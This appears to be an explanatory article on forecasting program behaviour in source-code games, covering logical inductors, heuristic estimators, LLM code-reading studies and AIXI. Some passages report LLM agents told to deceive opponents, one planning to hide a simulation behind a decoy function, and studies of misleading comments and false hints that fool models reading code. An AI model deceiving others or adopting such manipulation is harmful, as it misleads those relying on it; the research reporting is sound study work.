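Some programs run forever even though the proof system can't prove that they do. The probability that such a program eventually halts stays above zero, even in the limit. But in a family A₁, A₂, … of these programs, the probability that Aₙ halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows, for any computable f. A predictor that only has to forecast what happens before the game ends can therefore learn to stop waiting for these programs to halt.

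This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem on the halting problem, because a logical inductor's probabilities can be wrong about any particular program and become reliable only in the long run.

### Moves that look random

Suppose Aₙ looks up a digit of pi at some enormous position, then defects if the digit is 7 and cooperates otherwise. The position grows so fast with *n* that the predictor can't calculate the digit in time. If there's no efficient way to pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, even using the market's own prices, the price of "Aₙ plays C" approaches 90 cents. It's plausible but unproven that the digits of pi meet this condition.

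A family can look random without meeting this condition. The program Q described earlier repeatedly replaces x with the remainder when x² + i is divided by 1,000,003, where i counts the passes of the loop. Suppose Aₙ runs this loop for 10ⁿ passes and cooperates if the final x is even. Each new x depends only on the previous x and the remainder when i is divided by 1,000,003. These two numbers have about a trillion possible combinations, so the values of x must eventually repeat in a cycle. An algorithm that finds the cycle can work out the final x for any *n* without running all 10ⁿ passes.

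A trillion steps is a lot of computation, but the number is fixed, and a limit on how fast a trader's running time can grow allows any fixed number of steps. Some efficient trader therefore uses this shortcut, and the prices eventually approach $1 for the cooperators and $0 for the defectors instead of staying near 50 cents. This could easily take more days than any actual predictor has.

Forecasts can be far off on average even when each probability is reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a single distant digit of pi. If opponents' moves are grouped this way, 50% is the right probability of defection for each opponent. But the tenth group contains a billion programs, nine tenths of all those so far. If they all defect, at least 90% of the opponents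 so far will have defected, despite a forecast of 50% for almost every one. A logical inductor's forecasts are guaranteed to be right on average only if it gets feedback, meaning that an efficient algorithm can find out how one opponent moved before the inductor has to forecast the next.

### The diagonal opponent

A diagonal opponent needs a threshold to contradict a probabilistic forecast. Suppose Aₙ computes the predictor's day-*n* price for "Aₙ plays C" and plays C exactly when that price is below 50 cents.

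Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 50 cents, and that it would approach 80 cents if the threshold were 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 50 cents, Aₙ would cooperate and the shares would be worth $1, so traders would buy them. If it were clearly above, the shares would be worthless, so traders would sell them. The price therefore gets so close to 50 cents that traders can't profit from knowing which side it's on.

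Traders' orders must change gradually as the price changes, so there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell. Without this continuity, a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price. It would always win, and no price would stop it from trading.

After day *n*, anyone with enough time to compute the exact price can tell what Aₙ did, but no efficient trader can find a consistent bias in the forecasts. If the proportion of opponents that cooperate converges, it converges to one half.

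The 50% forecast also helps the predictor choose a move. This opponent responds to the forecast, not to the predictor's action, so q and r are both about one half. Defecting then averages 3 points and cooperating averages 1.5, so the predictor should defect. If half of the opponents cooperate, the opponents as a group average 0.5 points against a predictor that defects.

### What the guarantees don't cover

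These theorems all concern long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices on day 23 to zero. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a game played on day 23, or on any other particular day.

They also don't provide a useful estimate of how long learning takes. For any margin of error, the prices eventually stay within it, but this may take an extremely long time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their convergence bounds poor and their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and can't concentrate on the statement that matters for the decision.

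A hostile programmer could exploit the lack of a deadline by writing a family of programs whose first million members cooperate and whose other members all defect. A logical inductor will eventually correct its forecasts, but a predictor that plays only once, against member 1,000,001, could lose that game.

A single unfamiliar opponent raises a further problem because it belongs to many families. The same program could be the 40th member of a family that nearly always cooperates and the 12th member of one that nearly always defects. In the long run, the prices must reflect every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. But the theorems don't determine which family should get more weight when the predictor has seen only a few members of each.

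The bet also requires q and r, which are conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of one statement given another as usual, by dividing the price of "both are true" by the price of the condition. They prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a statement produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that statement.

However, a deterministic predictor makes only one of its two moves. If it always defects against a certain family, the statement "I cooperate" is false for every member, and its price approaches zero as the inductor learns this. To find q, the predictor then has to divide one tiny price by another, and early prices may be inconsistent. In one of the paper's examples, the price of "both" is 12 cents and the price of the condition is only 1 cent, which would give a probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps the answer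 at 100%.

If the price of the condition is zero, the definition gives every statement a conditional probability of 100%. If the predictor cooperates, the opponent would then have a 100% probability of cooperating and also a 100% probability of defecting. A predictor that used this value of q might cooperate for no good reason. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well logical inductors answer questions about impossible situations. This is a serious gap for a predictor choosing its own move, because one of its two options is always impossible.

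### Estimating from the structure of one program

A logical inductor's forecasts depend on how similar statements turned out. For a single unfamiliar opponent, a probability estimated from the program's own structure would be more useful. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a heuristic estimator for this kind of reasoning. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of informal arguments about it, and returns an estimate that further arguments can change.

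The basic rule is to presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. Mathematicians have long reasoned like this. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam, who gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before anyone proved it.

For example, suppose an opponent always defects if the predictor defects, so r = 0. If the predictor cooperates, the opponent runs two long loops, which produce the whole numbers x and y, and cooperates only if both are even. The predictor has no time to run the loops. Since r = 0, it should cooperate if q is above one third.

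1. With no other information, x and y each have a 50% chance of being even. Presuming independence, the chance that both are even is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Cooperating would average 0.75 points and defecting 1, so the predictor should defect.
2. The predictor then notices that the second loop does the same calculation as the first and adds 2 at the end. So y is even exactly when x is, and the chance that both are even rises to 50%. Cooperating now averages 1.5 points, so the predictor should cooperate.
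3. If the predictor later finds a proof that x is odd, q falls to zero and it should defect.

Each estimate is reasonable given the arguments so far, and the predictor doesn't need to have seen any similar programs. Sampling the program's behavior on random inputs wouldn't help, because the predictor is estimating what the program does on one particular input.

Deciding which arguments to accept is difficult. The main problem Christiano and colleagues leave open is finding an estimator that handles the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. They describe a simple estimator and show that it is inadequate. In a game, the problem would be worse if the opponent's programmer could choose the arguments, because the programmer could point out every connection that makes cooperation seem more likely and leave the predictor to presume independence everywhere else.

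Later work has tried to specify what a good estimator must do. Neyman studies estimates about Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" operations. His requirements include linearity, meaning that the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates for its parts, and respect for proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

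Logical inductors have a similar property. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current probability for a statement approaches its current expectation of the probability it will assign on a later day. So a predictor that uses one can expect its forecast to change if it thinks for longer, but in the long run it can't systematically expect the forecast to rise. An algorithm for logical induction exists, although nobody could use it in practice, while researchers are still looking for a heuristic estimator that meets the similar condition.

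### Do capable agents need logic?

Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who both work on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, have disagreed about whether such a theory should include anything like logical reasoning. Both accept that an agent should learn from experience, but they differ over whether it also needs to form beliefs about mathematical statements as such.

An agent ultimately wants reward, but it can learn a lot by predicting its observations before it ever takes an action. Demski argues that it can likewise learn a lot by thinking about mathematical problems before it makes any relevant observations. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by working through imaginary games. If an agent does well in a situation on its first try, or picks up chess after very few games, he suspects that it has been learning from hypothetical cases.

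Demski holds that agents who know each other's source code are in something like a repeated game even if they play only once, because each can consider many similar games before it moves. He also endorses a condition, which he credits to Jack Gallagher, for testing a decision method on a sequence of similar problems. The method shouldn't be told what the sequence is, because working out which cases are relevant is part of the task. A predictor also has to work out which cases are relevant when its opponent belongs to several families at once.

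Kosoy prefers to start from what an agent achieves. Her usual standard is a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. She can show how prediction helps meet that standard, but isn't convinced that logic does. An agent can only run a program for a limited time, and she doubts that proving theorems about longer computations leads to practical methods that outperform simpler ones without logic. To study agents that read each other's code, she would pair up members of a population of learners for one-off games and let them learn from experience how to interpret source code.

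Kosoy sketched a way for an agent to benefit from thinking before it observes. In her Turing reinforcement learning, a learning agent can run any program on a computer for a limited time. Suppose part of the agent's environment behaves like a short program that takes an hour to run, but the agent has to act within a second. Another program gives the same answers in a millisecond, but it's so long that discovering it from observations alone would take an enormous amount of data. When it doesn't need to act, the agent can run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It can then use the short program to understand its environment and the fast one to act.

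Demski agreed that this captures part of his idea. He also accepted that logical induction is infeasible, and concluded that humans must judge mathematical claims in some other way, which a theory should still explain. Logical induction was one of the influences that moved Kosoy away from agents that need a complete model of the world, but she didn't think logic was the important part of it.

Kosoy's approach has one clear advantage for predicting what a program will do. If every program halts, every forecast concerns a computation that could in principle be run, so an agent can practise on smaller programs and check its answers without formal logic. But if the opponent takes a trillion steps and the predictor has time for only a billion, practice on small programs supports only a guess that the larger one behaves similarly. A short proof about the loop in Q would show whether it does. An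 agent could perhaps learn to find such proofs by trial and error, and would then be using logic that its designer hadn't built in.

Neither Demski nor Kosoy had a theorem to settle the issue. Demski said he didn't know how to state his intuition in terms of learning theory, and Kosoy called her own proposal half-baked.

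## Arbitrary programs read by a language model

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text including source code, can already roughly estimate whether a program will cooperate from the text of that program alone. The program can be in an ordinary programming language, and the model doesn't need a proof system or any record of similar opponents.

### A test on 239 strategies

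*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, December 2025) introduced a test of this ability called SPARC. It uses 239 Python programs from Axelrod, a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. A model had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The experimenters found the correct answers by running the programs.

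They also prepared two harder versions of each program. One had no comments or informative class names, which often reveal the strategy. The other had meaningless strings in place of nearly all the names in the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
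| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other ten all did better when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they weren't just recognising famous strategies by name, though they may still have seen the library's code in training. Newer models have since replaced all twelve.

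An accuracy of 88% is hard to interpret because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many of the 239 programs always cooperate. If 70% did, answering "yes" every time would score 70%. The random programs also limit how accurate any reader could be. A program that defects with a probability of 5% in each round has about a 60% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so even a perfect reader would often disagree with the result of a single run. The models were less accurate on random programs.

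SPARC's question is also easier than predicting an opponent in a game with shared source code. The opponent in SPARC always cooperates, so no program has to analyse another program that is analysing it. A computer could run any of these programs for ten rounds almost instantly. A model's reading is more useful when the predictor can't run the code.

### Models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pairing played ten matches of ten stages. At each stage, the model read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage, wrote a plan in words, and turned the plan into a Python function. The two functions then played either the Coin Game or ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and get one point for each coin they collect.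 If a coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

The model never read the program it was about to face. Only its Python function received the opponent's current code, and the function could search or parse that text but couldn't consult the model. The functions used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many became variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves. The model still responded to the code it had read. A second model, GPT-4o, judged that all but 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage clearly reacted to the opponent's previous program.

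Some agents were instructed only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some were allowed to mislead their opponent. All three kinds of agent scored best against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't score much more than their opponents did.

In a simulation where higher-scoring types became more common, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose because the simulation compares only three sets of instructions, while Tennenholtz's definition requires that no other program would do better.

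One Coin Game match shows how a forecast can go wrong after the model has read the code. A deceptive agent, playing blue, summarised its opponent's last program as a fixed rule that nearly always heads for the red coin. It planned to simulate this rule one move ahead and hide the simulation behind a decoy function. The program it then wrote simulates the opponent openly, with no decoy. It also appears to give the simulated opponent the two coins in the wrong order, so that opponent nearly always heads for the blue coin instead. If the summary was right, the program acted on a wrong forecast.

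In a smaller experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to follow a looser version of CliqueBot's strategy by cooperating with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation. But the prompt also recommended starting cooperatively and using tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Following that advice could produce the same pattern without any useful comparison of code.

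### An approximate interpreter

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues use o4-mini as what they call an approximate interpreter of the opponent's code. They use source code because an agent controlled by a neural network can't usefully read another agent's network, which consists of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. A language model can read strategies written as source code.

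The method holds one player's program fixed and gives its text to the model, which writes a program in reply. The computer runs the two programs together and gives the model any error messages, the moves and the scores, and the model then revises its program. After several revisions, the players swap roles. The method returns the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

Lin and colleagues tried this on three games in which both players always get the same payoff. The Climbing Game is the one where a wrong forecast costs most:

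| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Player plays 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose a reader is sure that the opponent will play 1 or 2. Playing 1 is then better than the safer choice of 3 only if the opponent plays 1 with probability above 36/47, or about 77%. The programs reached the best outcome, 11 each, almost immediately, and did equally well in the other two games. In a harder task, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, the scores rose and fell from one revision to the next, and the method kept the sixteenth revision's programs.

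These results don't show how well o4-mini predicts behaviour, because Lin and colleagues don't report prediction accuracy. They also run every program against the opponent, so the model can correct a misreading after seeing the score, which a predictor that plays only once can't do. They chose cooperative tasks partly because the other player then has no reason to deceive.

### Asking the model for an argument

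*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, March 2026) tested whether models judge code more accurately if they have to set out a structured argument. In the main task, a model gets two patches (sets of edits to a program) for the same fault and has to decide whether they would produce the same results on the project's tests. It can search the project's files but can't run the project's code.

With the structured method, the model fills in a template. It describes what each patch changes, traces each test through the code, predicts whether the test would pass, and draws its conclusion from these claims. Ugare and Chandra call this semi-formal reasoning, because the argument is laid out like a proof but written in ordinary language.

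One pair of patches was meant to print the last two digits of a year. The first patch called `format`, which is normally a built-in Python function. Without the template, the model reasoned that both patches would turn the year 476 into "76". With the template, it looked up `format` and found that the file defined its own version, which expects a date and fails when given a number.

Ugare and Chandra tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both columns of this table give the percentage of correct answers when the model could explore the files.

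| Task | Model | Free-form reasoning | Structured argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| 200 patches compared with a correct one | Opus 4.5 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| 200 patches compared with a correct one | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3 | 87.0 |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Locating 90 bugs in five guesses | Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
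| Locating 90 bugs in five guesses | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Comparing the text of the patches without a language model got 73% of the 200 right, even with the similarity threshold that worked best on those same patches. The structured argument clearly improved on free-form reasoning for patches, but with it Sonnet gained almost nothing on the questions and did slightly worse at locating bugs. On the difficult pairs, the template raised the number of steps from 10 to 28, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the structure and how much from reading more of the code.

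A completed template can still be wrong. Sometimes the model didn't trace the code fully despite the instructions, or it guessed what a library function did from its name. In one code question, it carefully traced five functions but missed that later code handled the problem it had found, so it gave a confident wrong answer.

### How far to trust a verdict

A language model has no equivalent of soundness. It nearly always gives an answer, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Its reliability has to be estimated from a record of how often its earlier verdicts were correct.

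Overall accuracy isn't enough for this. The figures for the 170 difficult pairs imply that 100 were equivalent and 70 were different. With the template, Opus 4.5 recognised 93 of the 100 equivalent pairs but also called 12 of the 70 different pairs equivalent.

Suppose a predictor made errors at the same rates when sorting opponents into cooperators, which cooperate only if the predictor does, and defectors, which always defect. This table lists how often the verdict "cooperator" would be right and what the predictor would average by cooperating after that verdict, given the payoffs used here.

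| Cooperators among all opponents | Verdict "cooperator" is right | Average from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 2.53 |
| 10% | 38% | 1.13 |
| 5% | 22% | 0.67 |

Defecting would bring 1 point in every case, so following the same reader works well in the first population, is barely worthwhile in the second, and is harmful in the third.

A language model can also output a probability for its prediction, such as 90%. This is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions it makes with that confidence come true. Theorems about long-run calibration exist for logical inductors but not for language models, so the predictor has to compare the model's probabilities with outcomes and correct them. The correction may fail for a new kind of opponent.

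### Code written to mislead the reader

The biggest danger of relying on measured accuracy is that an opponent's programmer can choose a program that fools the model. With access to the same model, the programmer can keep rewriting a defecting program until the model predicts that it will cooperate. An error rate of 12% on ordinary programs doesn't limit the error rate on programs selected this way.

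Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, measured how misleading text affects models that predict a program's output. They added false information to 1,279 short Python problems without changing what the programs computed. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't measure what current models can do.

The first version of the study appeared in April 2025. When 17 models had to answer immediately, false comments scattered through the code reduced their accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

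A more targeted method adds a plausible but false hint about the result. Reasoning models responded to these hints very differently, as the percentages of correct answers on 479 of the problems show:

| Model | Clean code | With a false hint |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | 71.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 79.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |

With the hints, o3-mini did worse when it was set to reason for longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely changed, but it produced nearly three times as much text before answering. In four cases, QwQ-32B worked out the correct answer, repeatedly rechecked it because it contradicted the hint, and finally repeated "Hmm" thousands of times. An opponent could use false hints to make a predictor answer wrongly or run out of time.

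Telling a model to ignore comments is only a partial defence. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 got 92% of these 479 problems right on clean code and 70% when the code had false comments. Telling it to ignore comments raised the 70% to 82%. A predictor can do better by deleting the comments before the model sees the code, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did in SPARC.

But a programmer can also put false statements into parts of the code that the predictor can't safely delete. Lam and colleagues found that when models answered immediately, misleading messages in print commands did almost as much harm as misleading comments. Names can mislead too, as `format` did by accident. Scrambling every name would remove most such clues, though it lowered the best models' scores by a few percentage points in SPARC.

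### Adding a proof checker

A predictor can ask the model for a formal proof as well as a verdict, then have a proof checker verify every step. Misleading comments in the source code can't make the checker accept an invalid proof. If the proof passes, the forecast no longer depends on the model's reliability. If it fails, the predictor still has the model's verdict, but no guarantee that it is correct.

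Duclaux and colleagues divided the work this way for their Lean 4 library of programs, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models. A model can also use the checker's responses to revise a proof that fails.

Suppose DupocBot asked a language model for proofs instead of searching through every text of up to *k* characters. It would still be safe from exploitation, because it would still check every proof. But the argument that it cooperates with its copy would fail, because that argument relies on the program finding a proof of at most *k* characters whenever one exists, and a language model might miss it. Running the full search whenever the model finds nothing would fix the argument, but those cases would again require the computation that the language model was meant to avoid.

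A language model can correctly predict what a program will do without being able to prove it. Ugare and Chandra cite a 2026 study by Oren Sultan and colleagues in which language models predicted whether programs halt about as well as specialised tools did, but often failed to give valid proofs. A programmer who wants the predictor to cooperate can sometimes supply the proof. For example, Q, the program with the trillion-pass loop, could come with the short proof that it returns C, which the predictor would only have to check.

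The formal statement also has to describe the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues can manage this because they build all their programs from ten basic, exactly defined constructions. Ugare and Chandra consider it impractical for arbitrary software that uses many languages and libraries. If someone translated the patch above into logic and assumed that `format` was Python's usual function, the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong program. A language model could do the translation, but the forecast would then depend again on the model's reading of the code.

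Checking only some of the model's claims is less demanding. Ugare and Chandra describe a 2025 method by Meghana Sistla and colleagues that translates a model's statements about code into simple logical facts, then tests the model's reasoning with a conventional program analyser. The method confirmed some correct verdicts about variables used before being given a value, and caught some incorrect verdicts that two programs were equivalent.

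## A universal learner read from its source code

A universal learner is the main example of a program that is short, clear and free of tricks, but whose code still reveals little about its next action. It is an agent designed to learn any pattern in a very broad class, such as all the patterns that a computer could generate. Its code describes how it learns, but its behaviour depends mostly on the data it has seen, which a predictor with only the code doesn't have.

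### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the standard model of universal learning in 1964. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let fair coin tosses supply the bits of its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Coin tosses produce a particular 10-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs get most of the weight.

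To forecast the next symbol, the learner divides the prior of the string that includes it by the prior of the string so far. This removes every program inconsistent with the data and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter derives a limit on the learner's errors when a program generates the sequence. The shortest such program has K bits.

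1. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sum, so the learner's probability for the sequence never falls below 2^(−K), however long the sequence gets.
2. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to each symbol in turn. If aₜ is the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came at step t, the sum of all the −ln aₜ is therefore at most K ln 2.
3. For any a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. So the sum of all the squared errors (1 − aₜ)² is at most ½ K ln 2.

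Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences that involve chance:

Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant

Here μₜ is the true probability that the next symbol is 0, given the symbols so far, and ξₜ is the learner's estimate of it. E is the average over the sequences that might occur, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 35, ignoring the constant.

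If the sequence involves no chance, a learner that always guesses the likelier symbol makes at most K wrong guesses, because each one at least halves the probability in step 1, and that probability can't fall below 2^(−K).

The proof uses the learner's formula but none of its data, so a predictor can establish the guarantee before the learner has observed anything. The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors happen. For example, a short program can print a million zeros and then ones forever. A learner watching its output could guess correctly for almost a million rounds and then be wrong at the first 1, which might be the round the predictor cares about.

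No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because calculating ξ requires knowing which programs would eventually output x. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a more general argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable learner can learn every computable sequence. For any computable learner, a diagonal opponent can compute the learner's forecast at each step and output a symbol to which the learner gave at most a 50% chance.

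A computable learner can still have a similar guarantee for a smaller set of hypotheses. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the learner gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Sterkenburg measures performance by log loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities given to the symbols that occurred. The learner's log loss therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most −log₂ w, or three bits if w is 1/8, and this short proof covers all of the infinitely many possible histories.

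### AIXI and AIXItl

Solomonoff's learner only watches, while Hutter's ideal agent AIXI also acts. Hutter introduced it in a report of 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In each round k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. It chooses its action by this rule, where m is the last round it plans for:

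aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ … eₘ | the history and the actions aₖ … aₘ)

Each "max" is a choice of action, each sum is an average over what the environment might do next, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest total. The prior ξ now covers programs that could be AIXI's environment, including any other players in it. As before, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), and AIXI drops the programs that don't fit its history.

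AIXI isn't computable either. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. It also has a limit on the length of proofs, which Hutter writes as l_P. It works like this:

1. Before the first round, it goes through all texts of l_P bits. It keeps a program p if one of these texts proves that p never overstates the reward it can expect.
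2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each round, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. Each program recommends an action and claims a future reward. If a program runs out of time, its claim counts as zero.
4. It takes the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl is therefore an agent that works by bounded proof search, although its proofs are about its own candidate programs, not an opponent. The preparation takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each round takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. If l is 100, the factor 2^l is about 10^30. The proof limit l_P usually has to be much larger than l. If it is 1,000 bits, AIXItl has to check about 10^301 candidate proofs before its first move. Hutter thinks a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy problems.

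The code is tiny. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the three limits. With the values above and t equal to a trillion, the limits take up about 60 bits.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claimed reward is always at least as high as that of any program that meets its length and time limits and has a short enough proof that it never overstates its reward. AIXItl may still choose a worse program's action over that of a program that acts well but can't justify a high claim. It also excludes a program that never overstates its reward if the proof of this is too long or doesn't exist.

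### One learner, two moves

A much smaller learner shows why the code alone doesn't determine the next move. Suppose this learner plays five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner and tries to maximise its total payoff. Its program always opens by cooperating, defecting, then cooperating again to test the partner. It then weighs four hypotheses about the partner, using a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the length of its program.

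The last two columns give the learner's total for rounds four and five, depending on its move in round four. It always defects in round five because the partner has no later round in which to respond.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Partner's first three moves | Total if the learner plays C | Total if it plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 bits | 1/8 | C, C, C | 8 | 10 |
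| Always defects | 3 bits | 1/8 | D, D, D | 1 | 2 |
| Tit for tat | 5 bits | 1/32 | C, C, D | 8 | 6 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 bits | 1/32 | Any, with a chance of 1/8 each | 4.5 | 6 |

There are eight possible histories, and the learner cooperates in round four after only one of them.

| Partner's first three moves | What the learner believes | Average from C | Average from D | Learner's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
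| C, C, D | Tit for tat 89%, coin 11% | 7.6 | 6 | C |
| C, C, C | Always cooperates 97%, coin 3% | 7.9 | 9.9 | D |
| D, D, D | Always defects 97%, coin 3% | 1.1 | 2.1 | D |
| Any other | Coin 100% | 4.5 | 6 | D |

The code and the prior are the same in every row. A predictor that has read them can prove that the learner plays C in round four if and only if the partner's first three moves were C, C, D. If the predictor doesn't know the history, it has to estimate how likely that history is. If it gives a 70% chance that the partner plays tit for tat and a 30% chance that the partner always defects, it should forecast a 70% chance that the learner cooperates.

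The predictor can't tell what the learner will do because it doesn't know the learner's input, the history of earlier rounds. It could list the learner's reply to every possible history, but the number of histories doubles with each round and exceeds 10^15 after 50 rounds. Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle, since the learner's program always halts and is easy to analyse.

A predictor that knows the history can repeat the learner's arithmetic and compute its move exactly. Part of the history may be enough. For example, if the partner opened with D, the learner will defect in round four whatever the partner did next.

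The predictor can't feasibly repeat AIXItl's calculation, but AIXItl's rule for choosing programs sometimes allows a shortcut. Suppose one candidate program outputs C with a reward estimate of 7, and the predictor can prove that no plan starting with D has an expected reward above 6. AIXItl only considers programs that have been proved not to overestimate their reward, so if the proof system is sound, no candidate that outputs D can have an estimate above 6. AIXItl therefore plays C, and the predictor doesn't need to run the other candidates. Proving the limit of 6 is probably the hard part, because the expected reward is an average over all possible environment programs, including some that may never halt.

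A predictor that knows the learner's true environment can also infer that the learner's forecasts will be close to the truth after enough data, and then work out the best action. This fails if two actions are nearly equal in value, because a small remaining error can change which one the learner chooses. It can also fail if the learner has no evidence about the action it hasn't been taking.

### When the prior decides

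Changing the prior can change the move even if the history stays the same. In the example, suppose the tit-for-tat program is four bits longer. After C, C, D, the learner then assigns a coin-tosser twice the probability of a tit-for-tat player. Cooperating averages about 5.7 points and defecting averages 6, so the learner defects.

In that small example, more data would usually correct the learner. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI's prior can fix its behaviour indefinitely. For any computable policy π, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected reward stays above some small number ε. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the argument goes like this:

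1. Take an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π. After any deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
2. Give this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts out 99% sure that deviating leads to hell.
3. While AIXI follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no evidence ever changes the 99%.
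4. Deviating brings nothing in the first environment and at most 1 in the others, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε, so AIXI follows it.

This prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so AIXI hasn't ruled out the true one, but it never runs the experiment that would reveal it.

Dividing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs by 5 puts them on the same scale, so mutual defection earns 0.2 per round. If π is "always defect", AIXI can defect forever against a tit-for-tat player, even though cooperation would earn 0.6. If π is "always cooperate", AIXI cooperates until its partner's defections lower the expected reward of cooperating to about ε.

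A dogmatic prior makes AIXI easier to predict as an opponent. The prior is part of the source code, so a predictor that reads the code can conclude that AIXI will follow π, as long as the predictor can also show that π's expected reward is above ε. The predictor needs only a rough idea of the history.

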